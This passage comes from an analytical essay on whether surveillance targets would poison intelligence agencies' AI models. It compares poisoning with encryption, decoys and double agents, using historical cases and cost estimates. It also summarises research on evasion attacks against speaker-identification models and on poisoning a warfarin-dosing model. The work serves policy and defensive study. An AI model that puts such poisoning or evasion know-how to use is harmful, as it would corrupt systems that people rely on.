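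The KGB may also have misjudged what it would lose by doing nothing. Blake knew about the cables but apparently not about a flaw in Soviet teleprinters that, according to the NSA's history, let analysts read encrypted messages. If so, the KGB thought it was giving away routine phone calls when it was giving away much more. Pachesny points out that the evidence conflicts, since Frank Rowlett, a senior NSA official at the time, said that this breakthrough played no part in processing the tunnel's telegraph traffic. Either way, the recordings revealed Soviet units in Germany that the Americans had not known about, according to a history published by the Department of Defense.

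### Deceptions that nobody found

In this small set of cases, targets that learned a channel was monitored mostly avoided it or left it alone. Deliberate deception may be more common than these cases suggest, because a deception that works well may never become public. Suppose historians knew of ten targets that had discovered a channel was monitored, and only one of them had used it to lie. If lies were one-fifth as likely as other responses to become known, the true share of liars would be about 36 per cent, not 10.

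The known deceptions are also unusual. The Americans won at Midway and willingly explained how. India's 1998 nuclear test revealed the concealment that preceded it. If India had prepared just as carefully and then cancelled the test, outsiders might still believe that nothing had happened at Pokhran that spring. A militia whose false calls fooled an agency would have no reason to publish its methods, and the agency might have filed the calls as genuine.

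Even people with access to all the records can misread a case. In August 1956, the CIA reviewed the evidence on how the Soviets had found the Berlin tunnel and blamed unusually heavy rain and a cable in poor condition. It believed this for nearly five years, until a defector from Eastern Europe exposed Blake.

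## What poisoning costs compared with concealment and deception

The KGB did not plant false information on the tapped Berlin cables, partly because one detected lie could have exposed its spy George Blake. Most surveillance targets have no such spy to protect, but they have alternatives to poisoning. A group that wants to protect a courier can encrypt its messages, stop using phones, set out decoys or feed false reports to analysts. Poisoning is worth trying only if it works better than these methods for the same effort.

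Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what it costs to poison an intelligence model. In *Hiring a Hackable Colleague*, a master's thesis on AI in intelligence work, Lievisse Adriaanse (2024) notes that research on attacks against AI is rarely combined with research on how agencies process intelligence. Some of the costs below are therefore rough estimates.

### What a poisoner pays for

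The first cost of poisoning is finding out about the system. Newspapers and court rulings are nearly free, but they seldom reveal the model's features, labels or retraining date, and learning those usually takes a spy. In an article for the Lieber Institute, Major Conti calls poisoning "relatively low-cost", but only a state could afford to recruit the insider he thinks would work best.

The target then has to produce enough believable traffic. Krohley (2025), in *Anchoring Intelligence*, an essay on synthetic deception, warns that the US military's AI platforms are only as good as their inputs. Suppose ten phones each make four five-minute staged calls a day. Counting both callers, that takes nearly seven hours of people's time a day. Software can now write the scripts and imitate the voices, so the calls will probably take less of people's time. But if the model uses only metadata, somebody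 still has to carry each phone on its false journeys.

Keeping up the staged calls until the model is retrained multiplies the hours of work. Two weeks of calls take about 93 hours. If the agency retrains every 180 days, a target would have to stage calls for 270 days to be sure of filling a whole 90-day window. That comes to 1,800 hours, about a year's work for one person.

A group that plants false calls also has to keep its own members from believing them. A driver who forgets which calls to ignore may turn up for a delivery that doesn't exist.

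The false data can also expose the people who send it. If ten phones start using similar scripts in the same week, an agency has a reason to link them, even if it had never done so before. The group's own effort may then reveal who its members are.

### Encryption and silence

Encryption requires far less knowledge than poisoning. The user doesn't need to know which agency is listening, what model it uses or when it retrains. Signal is free to use and funded mainly by donors. In 2023 its president estimated that running it would cost about $50 million a year by 2025. The app keeps working as long as people use it, and it rarely confuses them, because they can still say what they mean. It leaves some metadata, and it offers no protection if police or spies get into the phone.

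Paying more doesn't always buy more protection. EncroChat, a company whose customers included many drug traffickers, charged about €1,000 for a phone and €1,500 for a six-month subscription, or roughly €4,000 for the first year. French and Dutch police got into the system and read millions of messages before it shut down in 2020.

Avoiding phones and the internet requires no equipment, but it slows communication. Osama bin Laden's compound in Abbottabad had no telephone or internet connection, and couriers carried his messages by hand. American officials valued the house at about $1 million and said the missing phone line was one of the things that made it suspicious. The lack of a phone could have gone unnoticed in a poorer house in a village where few people had one.

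### Decoys

A decoy has to resemble the real object in sensor data, so its owner needs some idea of what the sensor can detect. Inflatech, a Czech manufacturer, said in 2023 that its inflatable decoys cost between about $10,000 and $100,000 each. This is expensive for a militia but cheap for an army protecting a tank worth millions. Decoys also need crews. In the Second World War, about 1,100 soldiers in a US Army deception unit later known as the Ghost Army used inflatable tanks, recorded sounds and false radio traffic to imitate forces of up to 30,000.

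The owner of a decoy often finds out whether it worked. Ukrainian officials said in 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. The owner also knows which objects are false and can tell its own troops. An enemy that recognises a decoy may uncover the deception, but it doesn't normally learn who made the decoy.

Decoys can also fool targeting systems that use AI. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a Chinese exercise in the Gobi Desert in which one side set out false guns and imitated the signatures of troops. The other side used AI-assisted targeting and fired at the decoys, which revealed the positions of its own guns, and it lost more than half of its firing units. The Chinese military ran the exercise and announced the result, so this is not an independent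 test.

Chinese military writers list poisoned data alongside decoys, coatings that change a vehicle's appearance, and electronic noise. But the training and research that Defense One cites as evidence of these ideas in practice involve decoys and false signals, as do most of the products it found on sale, such as inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. The software it lists is marketed for defending AI models, though it could also help someone learn to attack them. China's military is large and has every reason to explore poisoning, but public evidence suggests it is further along with decoys.

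Analysts disagree about whether AI will make hiding harder in general. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that it could help those hiding at least as much as those searching. The MIT Security Studies Program's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, which introduces a RAND report on this and related questions, says research is still at an early stage.

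### Double agents and false traffic

Feeding false reports to analysts takes skilled people and a lot of writing. Juan Pujol, the double agent whom the British called Garbo, invented 27 sub-agents, and he and his MI5 case officer wrote the Germans 315 letters averaging about 2,000 words each. Other British officials had to decide which true information to give away so that the false reports would be believable. An analyst who hears only harmless talk on a suspect's phone, such as wedding plans, will eventually become suspicious, so a poisoner may have to give away true information too.

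The Germans paid for much of this. Masterman estimated that they supplied about £85,000 in cash to the whole double-agent system between 1940 and 1945. The payments were also feedback, because a service is unlikely to keep paying agents it no longer believes.

The British had to coordinate hundreds of false stories so that none contradicted another, and one mistake could have discredited several agents at once. Running double agents is as demanding as poisoning in that respect. But an analyst who trusts a source may act on a single letter, whereas a single call among millions hardly affects a model. Even 630,000 words would be only about 0.0006 per cent of the text that trained Unit 8200's language model.

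### The cost of one success

A cheap attempt can be an expensive way to get a result if it usually fails. Let $C$ be the total cost of one attempt, including the risks. Poisoning succeeds only if the agency collects the channel, uses the material for training, retrains at a suitable time and ends up with a model that has shifted as intended. The average cost of a success is then

$$\frac{C}{p_{\text{channel}}\; p_{\text{use}}\; p_{\text{timing}}\; p_{\text{shift}}}$$

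Each $p$ is the chance that a step succeeds, given that the earlier steps did. If each is one half, their product is one-sixteenth, so a successful poisoning takes sixteen attempts on average. A decoy needs only to be seen and believed, so with the same chance at each step, a successful one takes four attempts on average.

These chances are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for an intelligence agency. The gap between the methods depends heavily on them.

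| Chance at each step | Poisoning attempts per success | Decoy attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 123 | 11 |
| 50% | 16 | 4 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 1.6 |

At $10 an hour, two weeks of staged calls would cost about $930 in wages per attempt at poisoning, and about $15,000 per success. Four inflatable decoys at $10,000 each would cost $40,000, so poisoning could be cheaper, counting only wages. But decoy tanks don't conceal a courier, whose alternative to poisoning is a free encrypted app.

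The risk of exposure probably matters more than wages. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of exposing the group, the chance of exposure is about 28 per cent over sixteen attempts and 8 per cent over four.

The successes would also be spread unevenly across groups, which the average doesn't show. Whether the agency collects a channel and whether it trains on it may stay the same from one attempt to the next. If each condition has a one in two chance of being true, three groups in four would never succeed, however often they tried. The fourth would succeed in about one attempt out of four. Without feedback, no group could tell whether it was one of those that could succeed.

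Persistence and spies improve the chances, but both add to the cost.

| What the target does | Channel | Use | Timing | Shift | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses everything | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 16 |
| Continues until a round is certain to use some of its calls | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 8, each longer |
| Has a spy who confirms the channel and its use | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4, plus the spy |
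| Has a spy who also supplies the date | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2, plus the spy |

Under the 180-day schedule, two weeks of calls have a 58 per cent chance of reaching a training round, so the group makes about 24 days of calls for each round it reaches. It can be certain of reaching a round by continuing for 90 days, but then each round takes 90 days of calls. Certainty alone would justify a longer attempt only if it less than doubled the effort. The 90-day attempt therefore makes sense only if filling more of the window also makes the model much more likely to shift.

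A spy who confirms the channel and its use saves twelve attempts per success, or about 1,100 hours of staged calls. No state would risk a source inside an intelligence agency to save that many hours. A state that already had such a spy for other reasons could get the information with little extra effort, but acting on it might still expose him.

### When a crude method works better

RAND's study of attacks on military AI directly compares a sophisticated method with some crude ones. Zhang and colleagues imagined an American system that records enemy speech and identifies speakers by voice. They used a publicly available speaker-identification network and Mandarin recordings of 100 people, then altered the recordings in four ways.

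| Change to the recording | Speaker correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Sophisticated attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The sophisticated attack adds faint noise calculated for a particular model. In another test, it made a transcription system transcribe "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward", though the altered recording sounded much the same to a person. The attack requires full knowledge of the model and about a minute of computing for each second of speech. It stopped working when the researchers played the altered speech into a microphone and sent it by radio.

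The crude methods require almost no knowledge. Cutting a recording's sampling rate, the number of times per second it measures the sound, by 10 per cent made the network much worse at recognising voices, and people couldn't hear the difference. From this and their other experiments, Zhang and colleagues concluded that there are often cheaper, more practical and more effective ways to hide from military AI than designing an attack on the model.

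The comparison is somewhat unfair to the sophisticated attack, which other researchers had designed to fool transcription rather than speaker identification. The crude changes were also easier to detect. Recordings with static, low volume or a reduced sampling rate formed separate groups when the researchers plotted them by acoustic properties, while the sophisticated ones were much harder to pick out. More recent attacks may narrow the gap. One, FAKEBOB, needs only to query the model and succeeded in 70 to 100 per cent of tests over the air, though researchers typically run such tests in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

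Cheap methods can also stop working quickly. In a radar experiment, metal reflectors about a foot wide reduced a vehicle detector's precision score from 57 to 32 per cent. After the researchers retrained the detector on images with reflectors, its score returned to 56 per cent. In a real operation, the reflectors would also have attracted attention by showing up as bright spots.

This work, which RAND published in 2022, tested evasion but not poisoning and left decoys to future research, so it can't show that poisoning isn't worth the effort. It does suggest that a target should try the simple methods first. A poisoner needs at least as much knowledge as someone designing an evasion attack and also has to wait for the model to be retrained. However, poisoning might let many undisguised calls go undetected, whereas a speaker using evasion has to disguise every call.

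### The argument that poisoning is cheap

Hershkovitz takes the opposite view in his 2026 memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies. He argues that poisoning is often easier to attempt than a conventional cyberattack, because the attacker doesn't need to break into a classified network. A few hundred poisoned examples can change a model, so even hobbyists and small activist groups could try it. He adds that the defender bears most of the cost, since detecting poison and restoring a model are expensive, and current detectors often do little better than chance when the poison is sparse.

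Much of this also holds for surveillance targets. They don't have to break in either, and an agency that suspected its intercepts were poisoned would face an expensive search. But in the memorandum's four main cases, the attackers or researchers could see much more than a surveillance target can.

Twitter users could read Tay's replies, and anyone could look up the schedule for copying Wikipedia or buy an expired web address, but an intelligence agency gives outsiders no comparable access.

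The Pravda network comes closer to an intelligence operation, but it works on the open web. Investigators found more than 1,900 links to its sites in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, including 922 in Russian. Its operators can count these links too, and replace any that editors remove. They also needed more than 180 websites and several years, so even this case is a modest effort mainly by the standards of a state.

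In the last case, researchers poisoned a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. By Hershkovitz's account, predicted doses changed for 75 per cent of patients by an average of about 93 per cent. The researchers already had the patient data and could optimise the poison against it. This is good evidence that a little poison can do serious damage once it is in the training set, but it doesn't show what it would take to get it there.

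The memorandum's section on military systems lists signal-classification models as at risk, but it gives no case of anyone poisoning a model through intercepted communications.

Its argument applies much better to agencies that build on public material. Hershkovitz notes that defence and intelligence agencies often fine-tune public models for their own use. Somebody who corrupted one of those public models could affect classified work without being under surveillance. For a state that wants to make intelligence models less reliable in general, this is probably easier than staging phone calls. It would not help a courier trying to evade a classifier trained on phone metadata, because web pages cannot change how that classifier treats his journeys.

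### What only poisoning offers

Encrypting a message protects that message, and a decoy usually fools the people or systems that see it. But one successful poisoning could affect all of the model's later assessments of similar people, even after the group stops making false calls.

The value of poisoning depends on how often the target benefits. If success cut the risk of a stop from 5 to 2 per cent for six months, the ten couriers who make 20 journeys a month would avoid about 3.6 stops over 120 journeys. With a one in sixteen chance of success, an attempt would save them about 0.2 stops on average. It is therefore worthwhile only if it costs them less than about a fifth of what they lose in a stop, and if they can't get the same protection from ordinary precautions.

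If poisoning works, a state with 1,000 journeys a month would avoid about 180 stops in six months. Allowing for the same chance of failure, that averages 11 stops avoided per attempt. The state might need more false traffic to protect more kinds of journey, but probably not fifty times as much. So poisoning makes more economic sense for a target that will face the same model thousands of times, which is usually a state.

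Conti suggests combining poisoning with camouflage and decoys, so that the model's error and the false scene reinforce each other. He also sees a benefit if an enemy loses trust in its AI and returns to slower human analysis. If the aim is to create doubt, though, the easiest method may be to spread a rumour that the data is poisoned, since the agency would have to investigate even if the rumour was false.

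### Poison as a by-product

A target may also poison a model without any extra effort, because ordinary deception and concealment produce false data anyway. Jacob Simpson describes one way this can happen in a 2020 article for The Forge, an Australian defence website. He points out that nobody has real data on wars that haven't happened, so armies will train some of their models on simulations based on what they believe about the enemy. If an army deceives the enemy's planners about how it fights, they will build that false belief into their own training data.

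Simpson expects the advantage to last only for the opening of a conflict, because the system will then learn from real events. The poisoning he describes also depends on simulated data, but an agency that sorts phone users has plenty of real calls, though it may have data on very few real couriers.

He describes another route that fits surveillance better. If a model continuously learns what normal activity looks like, a force can repeat an unusual activity until the model treats it as normal. Egypt did this to human analysts in 1973. It called up and dismissed its reservists some twenty times that year, and Israel spent about $10 million mobilising in May in response to Egyptian preparations. When Egypt mobilised in October, Israeli intelligence judged it another exercise until shortly before the attack. A model trained on the first nine months of 1973 would have made the same misjudgement,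 and Egypt would have poisoned it with exercises that also trained its troops.

The error a model learns depends on the kind of deception. Camouflage that nobody notices teaches a model to overlook hidden tanks, much as India's concealment at Pokhran could have taught one to overlook a test site. If an inflatable tank fools the engineers, they may label it "tank", and the model learns to classify inflatables as tanks. That makes the next decoy more convincing but doesn't help hide a real tank.

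Encryption and silence mostly leave gaps in the data rather than errors. Double agents can cause labeling errors, as a false tip about a courier might have done for SKYNET.

Discovered decoys can help the enemy. Zhang and colleagues point out that decoys can give the defender false examples to train on. An army whose inflatable tanks are found out may therefore have paid to supply the photographs that train the enemy's model to recognise them.
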